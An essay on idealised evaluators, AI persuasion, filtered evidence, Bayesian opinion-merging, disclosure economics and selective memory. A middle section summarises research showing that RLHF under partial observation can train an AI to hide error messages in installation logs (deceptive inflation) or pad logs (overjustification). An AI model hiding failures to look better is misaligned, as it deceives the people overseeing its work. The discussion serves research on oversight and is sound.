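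Most of us think that the AI should leave Bob alone, but we can't justify that from the scores alone. Suppose the AI offers violin lessons instead. A beginner might hate practising as much as Bob hates conspiracy theories, and a good player might love it as much as the believer loves them. The scores would be the same, yet many people would call the lessons a benefit. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable even if the mathematics stays the same. We have to judge the change itself, as well as what the person wants before and after it.

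They class CEV with approaches that give one reward function authority over the rest. Someone must choose that function, and serving it may still turn the actual person into someone who dislikes the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and he would then dislike the life it had helped him lead.

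One of their own proposals is to let the AI influence people only when every version of them would accept it. If $\pi$ is the AI's way of acting and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing, the condition is

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total reward the AI can expect when the person in state $\theta$ does the scoring. This protects Bob, but it also rules out the violin lessons, because the beginner objects to them. Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing will often be the only option that passes. An evaluator educated under this rule could learn nothing that any possible version of her would object to. The model also covers only states that the person can actually reach, which probably excludes the fully informed Nora.

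*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, takes a more practical approach to the same problem, with criteria for whether a conversation distorted the user's values or helped the user develop them. Signs of distortion include the user later feeling "talked into" a moral position, or resenting having let the AI decide for them. The user must also connect the regret to something the AI said or did. Relying on the user's own judgement is sensible, but it means the criteria can detect only influence that the user comes to regret. They would not count Bob the believer's conversion as distortion, because he does not regret it.

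### Four ways to protect the evaluator

The simplest protection is to isolate the evaluators. Dai suggested an AI whose final goal refers to what simulated people would conclude while living with others in a familiar, safe and supportive environment. No outsider could manipulate them, and they would not face situations they weren't ready for. But people in an isolated group can still persuade each other of something wrong. One critic said that in many situations he would trust the real people involved more than idealised people reasoning from a distance.

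A milder form of isolation would limit how much an AI can say and how quickly. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such limits reduced the AI's effect by about four points, but the AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Another protection is to let the evaluator change only in small steps, each approved by her previous self, as in Christiano's chain of Noras. This protects Bob well, because he would refuse the first conspiracy video. But many small changes can add up to one he would never have approved. If each Nora accepts a successor whose opinion differs from hers by two points on a 100-point scale, fifty handovers could move the opinion from one end to the other. The method can also preserve a bad starting point. If Bob already believed the conspiracy theory, he would approve only of successors who still believed it.

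A waiting period before each approval might help, since most of the persuasion in the experiments wore off within months. But it might also discard good lessons that people had forgotten. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the persuasion last.

Opposing advocates could correct each other's false claims and supply facts the other side left out. This seems promising because the participants noticed few falsehoods on their own, but the experiments didn't test it, since each conversation had only one persuader. The advocates would need similar abilities and equal time, or the one who could produce more claims might win. Someone would also have to choose which positions got an advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive AI systems could tilt public debates by deciding what their models will argue for.

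Finally, the evaluator could choose her own sources. A defender of idealised evaluators argued that no outside censor is needed, because if you think an experience would improve your judgement, your idealised self can decide to have it when she is ready. But she has to choose a source before she knows what is in it, and Bob the believer would choose more conspiracy theories. Dai points out that people who are sure of their values can tell their AIs to block any message that might change those values. People who think they still have something to learn can't protect themselves this way.

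Isolation and small steps tend to preserve the views the evaluator starts with, so they suit someone whose values are already fairly good. Advocates are more likely to correct bad values, but also more likely to corrupt good ones. Letting the evaluator choose her own sources could preserve her views or change them, depending on how curious she is. To pick the right protection, a designer would need some idea of what sort of person she is, which is part of what the extrapolation was supposed to find out.

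## Can filtered information stop evaluators from converging?

A designer who isolates an evaluator, assigns her advocates or lets her pick her own sources affects which true facts she hears. The effects of early imbalances may persist as she learns more, even if nobody lies to her and she reasons perfectly. Statisticians have proved, roughly, that two such evaluators' beliefs will come to agree if both see the same evidence. Filtering can lead them to see different evidence, and it can do harm even when they see the same evidence.

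### How shared evidence brings beliefs together

Suppose a government tries a new farming policy in thousands of villages. If the policy is good, 60% of villages will send in a favourable report, and if it is bad, 40% will. For each report, a person who follows Bayes' rule multiplies her odds that the policy is good by the probability of that report if the policy is good, divided by its probability if the policy is bad. A favourable report multiplies her odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and an unfavourable one by 40/60, or two-thirds. One of each cancels out, so her final odds depend only on her starting odds and the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable reports.

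Ruth starts 90% sure that the policy is good, and Karl starts at 10%. They read the same 50 reports from villages picked at random, and 30 are favourable. Favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by ten, so each of them multiplies their odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Ruth is now at 99.8% and Karl at 86%. After another 50 reports in the same proportions, Karl is at 99.7%, and the two barely disagree.

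In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general version of this result. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, explains, it applies to two people who have different beliefs about some process and watch the same stream of data from it indefinitely. Write $P$ and $Q$ for their probabilities. If $Q$ gives zero probability to everything that $P$ gives zero probability to, then

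$$\sup_A \big| P(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \big| \to 0$$

as the number of observations $n$ grows. Here $A$ stands for any event in the future of the data, so the formula means that their largest disagreement about what is coming shrinks to nothing. The person with probabilities $Q$ is certain that this will happen. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both of them are.

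The condition excludes people so stubborn that no evidence could change their minds. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes people who meet the condition as rational and "not too opinionated". If Karl had started at exactly 0%, no report could have moved him, because zero multiplied by 1.5 is still zero. People can also fail the condition without being stubborn, if they have never thought of the true explanation. Newton, for example, could not have given general relativity a probability, because it hadn't occurred to him.

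The theorem is about forecasts of the data. Suppose Ruth and Karl both know that an official passes on only favourable reports, however many unfavourable ones he has to discard. Each is certain that the next report will be favourable, so their forecasts agree. But neither has any reason to change their mind about the policy, so they can stay at 90% and 10% forever, even though they have the same evidence and meet the theorem's condition.

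### Ten favourable reports

Suppose two evaluators both begin at 50%. An official shows the first ten favourable reports, which she takes for a random sample. Her odds rise from 1:1 to $1.5^{10}$:1, which is about 58:1, or 98%.

If the reports had been a random sample, this confidence would be reasonable, because ten reports on a bad policy would all be favourable only about once in 9,500 tries. But an official who is looking for favourable reports can always find ten, so she reaches 98% whether or not the policy is good. He would have to read about 17 reports on average if the policy is good and 25 if it is bad, so misleading her takes little extra work.

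A second official shows the other evaluator ten unfavourable reports. This evaluator also takes them for a random sample and lowers his probability to 2%. Neither evaluator has heard anything false or made a mistake in arithmetic. With more reports of the same kind, each evaluator's judgement would settle, but the two would move further apart. Twenty favourable reports would take the first evaluator to odds of more than 3,000 to 1.

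They can undo this by exchanging reports. Each then has ten reports of each kind and returns to 50%. They agree again, but they have learned nothing about the policy, because the officials fixed the numbers in advance.

A third evaluator sees the same ten favourable reports as the first but knows that the official passes on only favourable ones. She doesn't know how many he held back. If he had enough reports to find ten favourable ones whether the policy was good or bad, then seeing them is equally likely either way, so she multiplies her odds by 1 and stays at 50%. She avoids false confidence but learns nothing about the policy. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, an index of essays on the subject, includes Scott Garrabrant's "Yes Requires the Possibility of No", whose title fits her case.

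Suppose someone now tells her how many reports the official had in total. The same ten pages can then support almost any conclusion.

| Reports in total | Favourable ones passed on | Unfavourable ones held back | Probability that the policy is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 98% |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 12% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 2% |

The first evaluator had to trust the reports a great deal to make her mistake. If she had allowed even a 1% chance that someone had picked out the favourable ones, she would have ended at about 61% instead of 98%, because ten favourable reports out of ten are very unusual in a random sample and easy to get by selection. If she had allowed a 10% chance, she would have ended at about 51%. An idealised evaluator would presumably be at least that suspicious, so a crude filter is more likely to leave her ignorant than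 to fool her. A cleverer official would include a few unfavourable reports. Seven favourable reports and three unfavourable ones look much more like a random sample, and if she took them for one, she would reach 84%.

### When knowing the filter repairs the damage

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky gives the general rule that an evaluator should consider both what she is told and the fact that someone chose to tell her. His example is the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides $100,000. A game-show contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, she should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If he opens a door only when she has picked the one with the money, she should keep door 1. She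 sees the same empty room in all three cases, but her best choice depends on the host's rule.

In the farming example, an evaluator who knows both the official's rule and the total number of reports can undo the filtering completely. If the official passes on all the favourable reports out of ten and she receives seven, she knows the other three were unfavourable. She reaches 84%, as she would if she had read all ten.

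If she receives only three, she should infer that he held back seven, and her belief falls from 50% to about 16%, even though everything she read was favourable. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* uses a similar model to show that people who hear a weak argument and become more confident of the opposite view may be reasoning correctly. They expect an advocate to use his best material, so they infer from a weak argument that he had nothing stronger.

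The economist Paul Milgrom studied sellers who choose which facts to show buyers. Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost. The customer might wonder what his other charts show. Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed in 1981 that this kind of suspicion can force the seller to disclose everything.

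Suppose furnaces come in grades 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller has a certificate of his furnace's grade that he can show or hide but cannot forge. Buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If no seller showed his certificate, buyers would expect a grade of 3, so sellers of grade 4 and 5 furnaces would do better to show theirs. The furnaces without visible certificates would then average 2, so the seller of a grade 3 furnace would show his. The average would fall to 1.5, and the seller of a grade 2 furnace would follow. Only the seller of a grade 1 furnace would have no reason to show his certificate, and buyers would infer the grade from its absence. Economists call this process unravelling.

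The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has a certificate, showing it costs him little, and she assumes the worst about anyone who hides one. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) works out conditions for unravelling with more general forms of buyer preferences and available evidence.

To see how it can fail, suppose half of the sellers never got a certificate, for reasons unrelated to quality. A buyer can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad grade or has no certificate to show. Sellers with certified grades of 1 and 2 can therefore stay silent without being identified, and the average grade of a silent seller's furnace is about 2.6. The evaluator who didn't know how many reports the official held back was in much the same position as this buyer.

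*Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses firms and political campaigns that learn about people individually and choose what to tell each one. The effects depend on how many senders compete and on whether people are wary of the data collection. The paper also shows that both senders and receivers can gain from selection. People don't have time to hear everything, and a buyer who cares about noise would rather read about noise than about paintwork.

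The same reasoning applies to opposing advocates. Yudkowsky says courts work on the theory that one side or the other has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. If one official passes on every favourable report and a rival passes on every unfavourable one, and the evaluator counts twelve and eight, she reaches 84%. If each is allowed exactly ten, the reports cancel out and she learns nothing. Yudkowsky thinks two biased arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but that many hard problems have more than two sides.

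He also warns against using filters as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone who hears such an argument and already knows her own side's case well has no reason to suppose there are further points in her favour she has never heard. The argument still counts even if its source is biased.

### Why reasoning about filters is hard

The simplest solution seems to be to tell an idealised evaluator the rule used to select her information, but someone has to supply that rule too. If the official who picks the reports also describes how he picks them, she needs an independent reason to believe him.

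Even a trustworthy account of the rule may not be enough. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematics of reasoning under uncertainty, argues this in an essay listed on LessWrong. He imagines a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker named Carol. The listener may even have a perfect description of Carol among the possibilities under consideration, so the argument does not assume that she is too complicated to understand.

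In a simplified version, the listener thinks that Carol may be reading out, one after another, every statement that follows from the rules of arithmetic. He can easily predict her next statement by running the same procedure himself. Her statements are true, so X is true if she will ever state it and false if she will ever deny it. To give X the right probability, assuming Carol is doing this, he would have to know today whether she will eventually state X or deny it. Logicians have proved that no computer program can work this out for every X, so a faster computer would not help.

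A reader restated the problem in discussion with Demski, saying that you can't fully account for Carol's statement without knowing why she made it, which in the worst case means knowing everything she will ever say. Demski conceded that his argument was aimed more at Bayesian reasoning in general than at filtering. The argument also describes a worst case. An evaluator who wants to know about farms can count the missing reports without solving any deep problem in logic. But if an AI far more capable than her chose the reports for its own reasons, she might be in a position more like that of Carol's listener.

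### Filters the evaluator imposes on herself

People also filter information themselves, because nobody can attend to everything. The philosopher Kevin Dorst illustrates this with a video of a room. Viewers who watch an exercise ball see it disappear, but few notice that a Christmas tree has gained lights and a blanket has turned into a sweatshirt. These changes are all visible, but viewers learn only the answers to the questions they happened to ask.

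Dorst modelled two groups who keep asking different questions about the same speaker, Professor Polder. Half of his comments are aggressive and half are insightful, and the two qualities are independent. Listeners have only enough attention to ask whether each comment was aggressive or whether it was insightful, not both. His critics always notice aggression, and they consider whether a comment was insightful only if it wasn't aggressive. His fans do the reverse.

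A critic starts out 50% confident that Polder's next comment will be aggressive. If it is, she notices and becomes 100% confident. If it isn't, she focuses on its insight and stays at 50%. On average she ends up at 75%, although only half of the comments are aggressive. After 100 comments, the average critic thinks about 75 were aggressive, and the average fan thinks about 50 were. If we count Polder as "rather aggressive" when more than 55% of his comments are aggressive, a typical critic is over 99% sure that he is, and a typical fan is about 10% sure.

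Every step follows Bayes' rule, and everything the critics notice is true, but the questions they ask depend on what is there to see. The connection need not be perfect. If critics notice aggression 90% of the time when it is present, and check for it half of the time when it is absent, they will still estimate on average that 60 comments out of 100 were aggressive. Dorst suspects that almost any such connection has a similar effect, though he describes this as work in progress.

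One reader added that chance alone could gradually turn some people into fans and others into critics. Suppose people start out equally likely to look for either quality, but noticing one makes them slightly more likely to look for it again. The same person could then become a fan or a critic depending on which comment she heard first, so her beliefs would fail route-independence.

A critic who knew her own habits of attention could correct for them. When she noticed herself thinking about a comment's insight, she could infer that it had not been aggressive and lower her probability of aggression to 0%, and her average would then be right. Dorst doubts that real people know their habits this well, but an idealised evaluator with the self-knowledge that Arbital and Railton call for might. Knowledge of these habits is one of the more useful kinds of information such an evaluator could have.

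Self-knowledge also makes it hard to filter on purpose. A woman might want to know whether her colleagues like her, but only if they do, so she asks a friend to pass on good news and otherwise say nothing. If she remembers this arrangement, she can infer the bad news from her friend's silence. A Bayesian who knows her own filter can't use it to become more confident on average, because the confidence she would gain from hearing good news is offset by what she would lose from not hearing it.

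Real people still manage to shield their beliefs from challenging information, partly by forgetting that they arranged to do so and partly by never quite admitting it. A participant in one discussion of AI alignment pointed out that many people don't want to find out whether their values would survive full information. They constantly go to church to reinforce their faith, for example, or they avoid talking to sceptics. This can earn them respect within their group, and the participant worried that people would one day ask their AIs to lock in such beliefs for the same reason.

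This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes to be extrapolated in the way they would wish. If a believer wishes never to hear from sceptics, an AI that respects this has to extrapolate his wishes without giving his idealised self the sceptics' arguments. An AI that includes those arguments puts his wish to know the truth above his wish to keep his faith, and he may not wish to know the truth at all.

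### When an AI's behaviour determines what people see

The farming official selected from existing reports, but an AI system can also affect what people see by changing what it does. This is a practical problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI systems. People compare two examples of an AI's behaviour and choose the better one. The training procedure fits a scoring rule to their choices, and the AI learns to get high scores. In effect, the procedure infers what people value from their judgements of what they have seen.

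Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model what happens if people see only part of what the AI did. They start from the usual model, in which a person who sees everything prefers behaviour $s$ to behaviour $s'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $G$ is the true value of the behaviour to her, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses the better option. With $\beta = 1$, she picks an option that is better by 2 points about 88% of the time. If she makes enough comparisons, her choices reveal $G$ up to a constant that doesn't affect what the AI should do.

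Lang and colleagues then suppose that she sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what the AI did. She now chooses according to the average value of the behaviours she thinks might have produced the log. A training procedure that assumes she saw everything will learn how good the AI's behaviour looks to her, which they call $G_{\text{obs}}$.

In one of their examples, an AI is installing software and can add a command that hides error messages. An empty log could mean that it tried and hid the failure, or that it never tried. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and doing nothing 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. An honest attempt is then worth 0.5 on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 0. But a person who thinks the two explanations of an empty log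 are equally likely will value the log at −3. Hiding errors will then seem to her to be worth 1.5 on average, so the AI learns to hide them. It would learn to be honest only if she were more than five-sixths sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the AI looks better than it would if it did what was truly best, and people overestimate it more. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the AI does something worse than it could to stop people underestimating it. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A person who is too suspicious takes this silence to mean that the AI did nothing, so the AI learns to fill the log with details the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole one-hour meeting describing last week's work to their advisor, leaving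 no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that these are the only ways to go wrong, in a certain sense. Assume that each behaviour always produces the same observation. Suppose training leads to behaviour that looks best but isn't, and that the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. Then the trained AI must be guilty of at least one of the two faults. The reason is fairly simple. Let $E^+$ be the amount by which a person overestimates some behaviour and $E^-$ the amount by which she underestimates it, so that

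$$G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$$

On average, the trained AI looks better than the best AI but is worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for the trained AI. People must therefore overestimate the trained AI more or underestimate it less.

In the furnace market, suspicion of silence brought out the truth with no drawback, but here it means that an AI must sometimes do worse work to prove that it did any. Lang and colleagues show that people who knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly would make neither mistake on average, but they describe this case as unrealistic.

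### What feedback cannot reveal

If the training procedure has an accurate model of what people believe when they look at a log, it can treat their feedback as a judgment of what they thought had happened. Yudkowsky similarly treated Fred's request for box A as a wish for the diamond he believed was inside.

Lang and colleagues show that this can still leave some of a person's values unknown. In the first software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI added the command that hides errors, so a person's feedback depends only on the average of the values she gives the two cases. If she thinks the cases equally likely, valuing both at 6 produces the same feedback as valuing one at 106 and the other at −94. An AI that inferred the second pair of values could have a strong incentive to hide errors.

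In general, two accounts of her values fit the same feedback if the difference between them averages out to a constant under every belief she might form. More feedback of the same kind will not help the AI choose between them. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. The second software example has no ambiguity, so the feedback is enough to determine her values.

They tested the idea on simulated people in four versions of these two examples. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them. Training that accounted for people's beliefs found it in three, though by their own theory one of those successes was luck. They also prove that small errors about what people believe lead only to small errors about what those people value, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. The test cases were tiny and artificial, and the researchers knew the simulated people's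 beliefs because they had written them.

Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of a limited number of features, and that a person values something by adding up its features, each weighted by how much she likes it.

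In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The first has some rule-breaking and a moral, and she gives it −3. The second has some non-linear storytelling and a moral, and gets 1. The third is scary and has a moral, and gets 0. The fourth has three times as much non-linear storytelling as the second and twice as much moral, and gets 4. The ratings give four equations with four unknowns, which have one solution. Alice likes non-linear stories (2) and scary ones (1), and dislikes morals (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

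In another example, someone reviews computer code and misses a security hole in one piece. If he never believes that any of the code has a security hole, an AI can't learn from his ratings what he thinks of security holes. It could conclude that he likes them, and nothing he has said would contradict it. If he also reviews a piece of code with a hole that he does notice, the AI can work out all of his values, as long as it knows that he missed the first hole.

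Lang and Forré's general condition is that the features people believe they see must, in combination, cover the features that can really occur. So if something bad can happen, people must sometimes believe it has happened. This is much weaker than requiring full information, since an evaluator could be wrong about many cases and still reveal everything she cares about.

But this requires knowing what the person believed, and Lang and Forré have only preliminary ideas about how to find out. They suggest using a large AI model to represent the features, and either telling it to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier version of the model that might share people's blind spots. They report no experiments. They also assume that the person's values stay fixed while she gives feedback, which leaves out cases where learning changes what she wants.

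### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Ruth and Karl started 80 points apart and ended up agreeing, but they had disagreed only about a fact. Both wanted the policy if it helped farmers. The same is true of the two evaluators who read ten reports each. They would vote the same way if they knew what was in the officials' drawers, so their opposing votes on the policy don't show a conflict of values.

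Suppose instead that the policy involves a dam, and everybody has read every report. All agree that the dam will raise farmers' incomes and destroy a stretch of wild river. Ruth thinks the higher incomes are easily worth the loss of the river, and Karl thinks they are far from worth it. If they would have felt the same whatever anyone had shown them, filtering didn't cause their disagreement, and exchanging reports won't end it. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't address what people should care about.

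Many disagreements lie between these two. Two people who argue about eating meat may both hate to see animals in pain, but one may have seen only films of well-run farms and the other only films of bad ones. They disagree about whether eating meat is acceptable because they disagree about how the animals live. Filtering explains their dispute, and showing each the other's films might end it.

It might not, though, if the films have changed what they care about as well as what they believe. Someone who has watched hundreds of hours of suffering may come to feel differently about animals, and may still feel that way after learning that most farms are better.

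If an evaluator's judgements are only evidence of what is good, filtered moral arguments can mislead her in the same way as filtered factual reports. For example, hearing ten arguments for one side can make her overconfident. If her desires instead make things good for her, the filter can't hide any further fact about her good, though it can still mislead her about what an option involves.

Pooling everything two people have heard is a reasonable way to find out which kind of disagreement they have. If they still disagree afterwards, that is some evidence that their values differ, but it is weak if either of them has kept asking only one kind of question or remembers only some of the answers.

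## Can selective memory stop evaluators from converging?

Two people can read the same reports and later rely on different ones because each has forgotten some. Forgetting can thus have the same effect as the officials' selection of reports in the farming example, which happened before anyone read them. It need not do any harm, since a person who forgets half of the good reports and half of the bad ones still has a fair sample. The problem is selective memory, which means remembering some kinds of experience more often than others.

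Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, worked out where such a person ends up in the long run. In their model, she repeatedly makes a choice and sees how it turns out. Her chance of remembering an experience depends on its kind, and she may recall it one week but not the next. Before each choice, she applies Bayes' rule to what she recalls, as if nothing else had happened, and picks the option that looks best for now.

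Some evidence supports the assumption that people forget selectively. In an experiment by Zimmermann, cited by Fudenberg and colleagues, people took an IQ test and received three pieces of feedback on how they compared with others. Everyone could recall the feedback straight afterwards. A month later, those with bad feedback were roughly 20% more likely to say they couldn't recall it, even though that answer could only lower their pay.

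### Two-thirds of the days

As an illustration, suppose Nora has joined the merchant navy, and half of her days at sea are good and half are bad. She recalls a good day with probability 0.9 and a bad day with probability 0.45. After 2,000 days she recalls about 900 of the 1,000 good days and 450 of the 1,000 bad ones. The share of good days in her memory is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.45} = \frac{0.45}{0.675} = \frac{2}{3}$$

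Nora recalls a slightly different set of days each time, but the share rarely differs from this figure by more than two percentage points. After 20,000 days it would stay even closer, so more experience would make her more confident in the wrong answer.

Her cousin Ada sails on the same ship and has the same good and bad days, but her memory has the opposite bias, so she comes to believe that one day in three is good. Both women's judgements settle, and neither would change if the days had come in a different order, but the two never agree. Shared evidence brought Ruth's and Karl's opinions of the farming policy together, but it doesn't remove a difference in what people remember.

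Only the ratio between the two rates matters. If Nora recalled 20% of good days and 10% of bad ones, she would have far fewer memories but still reach the same two-thirds.

### What a settled person must believe

Nora has her good and bad days at sea whatever she thinks of them. But people's beliefs usually affect what they do, which affects what they go on to experience and remember. Fudenberg and colleagues look for ways of acting that can survive this loop. In a simple version, write $p^*_a(y)$ for the true probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $y$, and $m(a,y)$ for the probability of remembering that experience. Let $\Theta$ be the set of theories $p$ that the person considers possible. If she always does $a$, the theories that best fit her memories are

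$$\Theta^m(a) = \underset{p \in \Theta}{\arg\max} \sum_y m(a,y)\, p^*_a(y) \log p_a(y)$$

With perfect memory, $m$ is always 1 and the true theory gets the highest score. Selective memory gives some outcomes more weight than others. An action is a selective-memory equilibrium if it is the best choice for someone who believes one of the highest-scoring theories, or who divides her belief among them.

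Suppose Nora considers only two theories, that 50% of days at sea are good and that 70% are. The first is true, but it fits her memories less well, scoring −0.468 against −0.431 for the second, so she becomes certain of 70%. If she thinks sailing is worthwhile only when more than 60% of days are good, she will keep sailing, which makes sailing a selective-memory equilibrium. With perfect memory, she would have become certain of 50% and gone home.

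Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if a person's behaviour settles, it must settle on a selective-memory equilibrium. The idea is that someone who repeats the same action forever accumulates many memories, and her beliefs come to fit them. If those beliefs favoured a different action, she would switch to it, which contradicts the assumption that her behaviour had settled.

This does not guarantee that she will settle. Fudenberg and colleagues add a separate condition for that. A single theory must best fit her memories whatever she does, and she must always have some chance of remembering something. Her beliefs are then certain to converge on that theory, and if it makes one action best, her behaviour settles too. The condition holds, for example, if she rightly thinks her actions don't influence the outcomes and her memory bias is the same whatever she does.

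Without it, she may keep reversing her choice. Suppose Nora chooses between the ship and the convent by asking herself how sociable she is. On the ship she mostly remembers the quarrels and concludes that she needs peace and quiet, but in the convent she mostly remembers the lonely evenings and concludes that she needs company. Each place gives her memories that favour the other, so she keeps moving between them however much experience she has.

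Selective memory can also distort judgements about other people. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a person takes IQ tests and works on projects with a colleague. Assume that each is good enough to succeed half the time, they share the work equally, and the projects succeed half the time. If she remembers her test passes twice as readily as her failures, she puts her own ability at two-thirds and infers from the projects' success rate that her colleague's is one-third. If she therefore does three-quarters of the work herself, the projects still succeed half the time. She now believes that her own share explains all of that success, since three-quarters of two-thirds is a half, and concludes that her colleague contributes nothing. She remembers the projects without bias, so her mistake about her colleague comes entirely from her selective memory of her own test results.

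### Remembering what one already believes

Many people would expect people to remember best what supports their existing beliefs. Fudenberg and colleagues define one version of this bias, in which a person more easily remembers outcomes that fit the theory she favoured at the start.

Karl began only 10% sure that the farming policy was good. Suppose it is good, so that 60 of every 100 reports are favourable, and that he recalls 45% of the favourable reports and 90% of the unfavourable ones. He then recalls 27 favourable reports and 36 unfavourable ones. The nine extra unfavourable reports multiply his odds by $(2/3)^9$, or about 0.026, and his confidence in the policy falls to 0.3%. With perfect memory, the same 100 reports raised his confidence to 99.7%. Ruth has the opposite bias, so she recalls 54 favourable reports and 18 unfavourable ones, and becomes practically certain that the policy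 is good. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't guarantee that they will converge, because it assumes that both retain everything they see.

Karl's bias depends on his first opinion and then stays fixed. If a person's memory instead favours whatever she currently believes, she may settle on either of two opinions. Suppose Nora goes to sea with no opinion about it. She recalls 90% of good days and 45% of bad ones while she thinks well of the sea, and the rates are reversed while she thinks badly of it. For simplicity, these rates are exact shares. Once she has an opinion, she will change her mind only if the days that contradict it outnumber those that support it by more than two to one.

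Such lopsided records are common in the first week and very rare after a year, so Nora soon becomes stuck at either two-thirds or one-third. She has about a 77% chance of ending at two-thirds if her first day is good, and the same chance of ending at one-third if it is bad. Her judgement settles but fails route-independence, because where it settles depends partly on the weather on the day she sailed.

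Kőszegi, Loewenstein and Murooka's model of self-esteem has the same circular structure. In it, people in a good mood recall more of their successes, and recalling successes puts them in a good mood. Fudenberg and colleagues treat this model as a case of their own model.

### A memory that holds only a few things

After 20,000 days at sea, Nora would recall 13,500 of them, which nobody could do. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) therefore studies people who recall only a few experiences, however many they have had. After $t$ experiences, they recall each one with probability $k/t$, so they always recall $k$ on average. Their memory is unbiased because every experience has the same chance of being recalled, but they still treat what they recall as everything that happened.

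If Nora recalls six days on average, she will recall more good days than bad about five times in twelve, more bad than good equally often, and equal numbers the rest of the time. Her opinion of the sea therefore never settles, and neither does her choice if it depends on that opinion.

How often she makes each choice may settle. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if these frequencies converge, they converge to a "stochastic memory equilibrium", in which a person's mix of choices gives her a mix of memories that leads her to make the same mix of choices again. If Nora and Ada both had memories of this kind, they might disagree on any given morning but choose the sea equally often over a year. An AI that consulted either of them once would get an answer that depended on which days she remembered.

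Extra options make the problem worse. In one example, a person recalls one experience on average, and trying an option once is enough to show whether it is good or bad. In the long run, she chooses the good option about 82% of the time when there is one bad option, and about 69% of the time when there are two. With perfect memory, she would end up choosing the good one every time either way. An evaluator with thousands of possible lives to compare would need a very large memory.

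As $k$ grows, the equilibria approach those of a person with perfect memory, provided that the person considers the true theory possible. Fudenberg's lecture slides *Selective Memory* (2024) show what can happen otherwise. Someone thinks that an outcome has a probability of either 90% or 10%, when it is really 50%, as with heads on a fair coin. Each extra head she recalls multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by nine, so she is 90% sure that it does if she recalls one more head than tails, and about 99% sure if she recalls two more. She will rarely recall equal numbers of each, so she swings from one confident belief to the other forever, and with a longer memory she is more confident at each swing.

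Selective memory can help a person who remembers very little. Suppose a dangerous storm strikes on one day in a hundred. If Nora recalls six days on average, and storms are no more memorable than other days, she will recall no storm about 94% of the time. If storms were ten times as memorable, that would fall to about 55%. She would then overestimate how common storms are whenever she did recall one, but that may be better than hardly ever thinking of them. Fudenberg and colleagues note that this benefit depends on her memory being limited, and that selective memory could only harm her if she had no such limit.

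### Groups that drop awkward reasons

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Daniel Singer and his colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether people who share everything they know correct one another's forgetting. Members of the simulated groups exchange reasons for and against a view. When all the members share everything and remember it perfectly, they end up with the same reasons and do not polarise. But if each member can hold only a limited number of reasons, she needs a rule for deciding which to drop.

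Singer and his colleagues compared three rules for forgetting reasons. Groups did not polarise when members forgot reasons at random or always forgot the weakest one. Groups tended to split into opposing camps when members forgot reasons that fitted poorly with their own view. Under this third rule, a member with a strong enough opinion counted each reason on her own side as twice as important as it was, and then forgot the least important one.

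For example, suppose Ruth favours the policy, Karl opposes it, and each has room to remember one more reason. They hear a reason of strength 1 for the policy and a reason of strength 1.5 against it. Each doubles the strength of the reason that supports their own view, so Ruth keeps the supporting reason (2 against 1.5), Karl keeps the opposing one (3 against 1), and they move further apart. If both had dropped the weaker reason, both would have moved against the policy. If the opposing reason had been of strength 2.5, Ruth would have kept that one instead, so people can still remember a strong enough argument against their own view.

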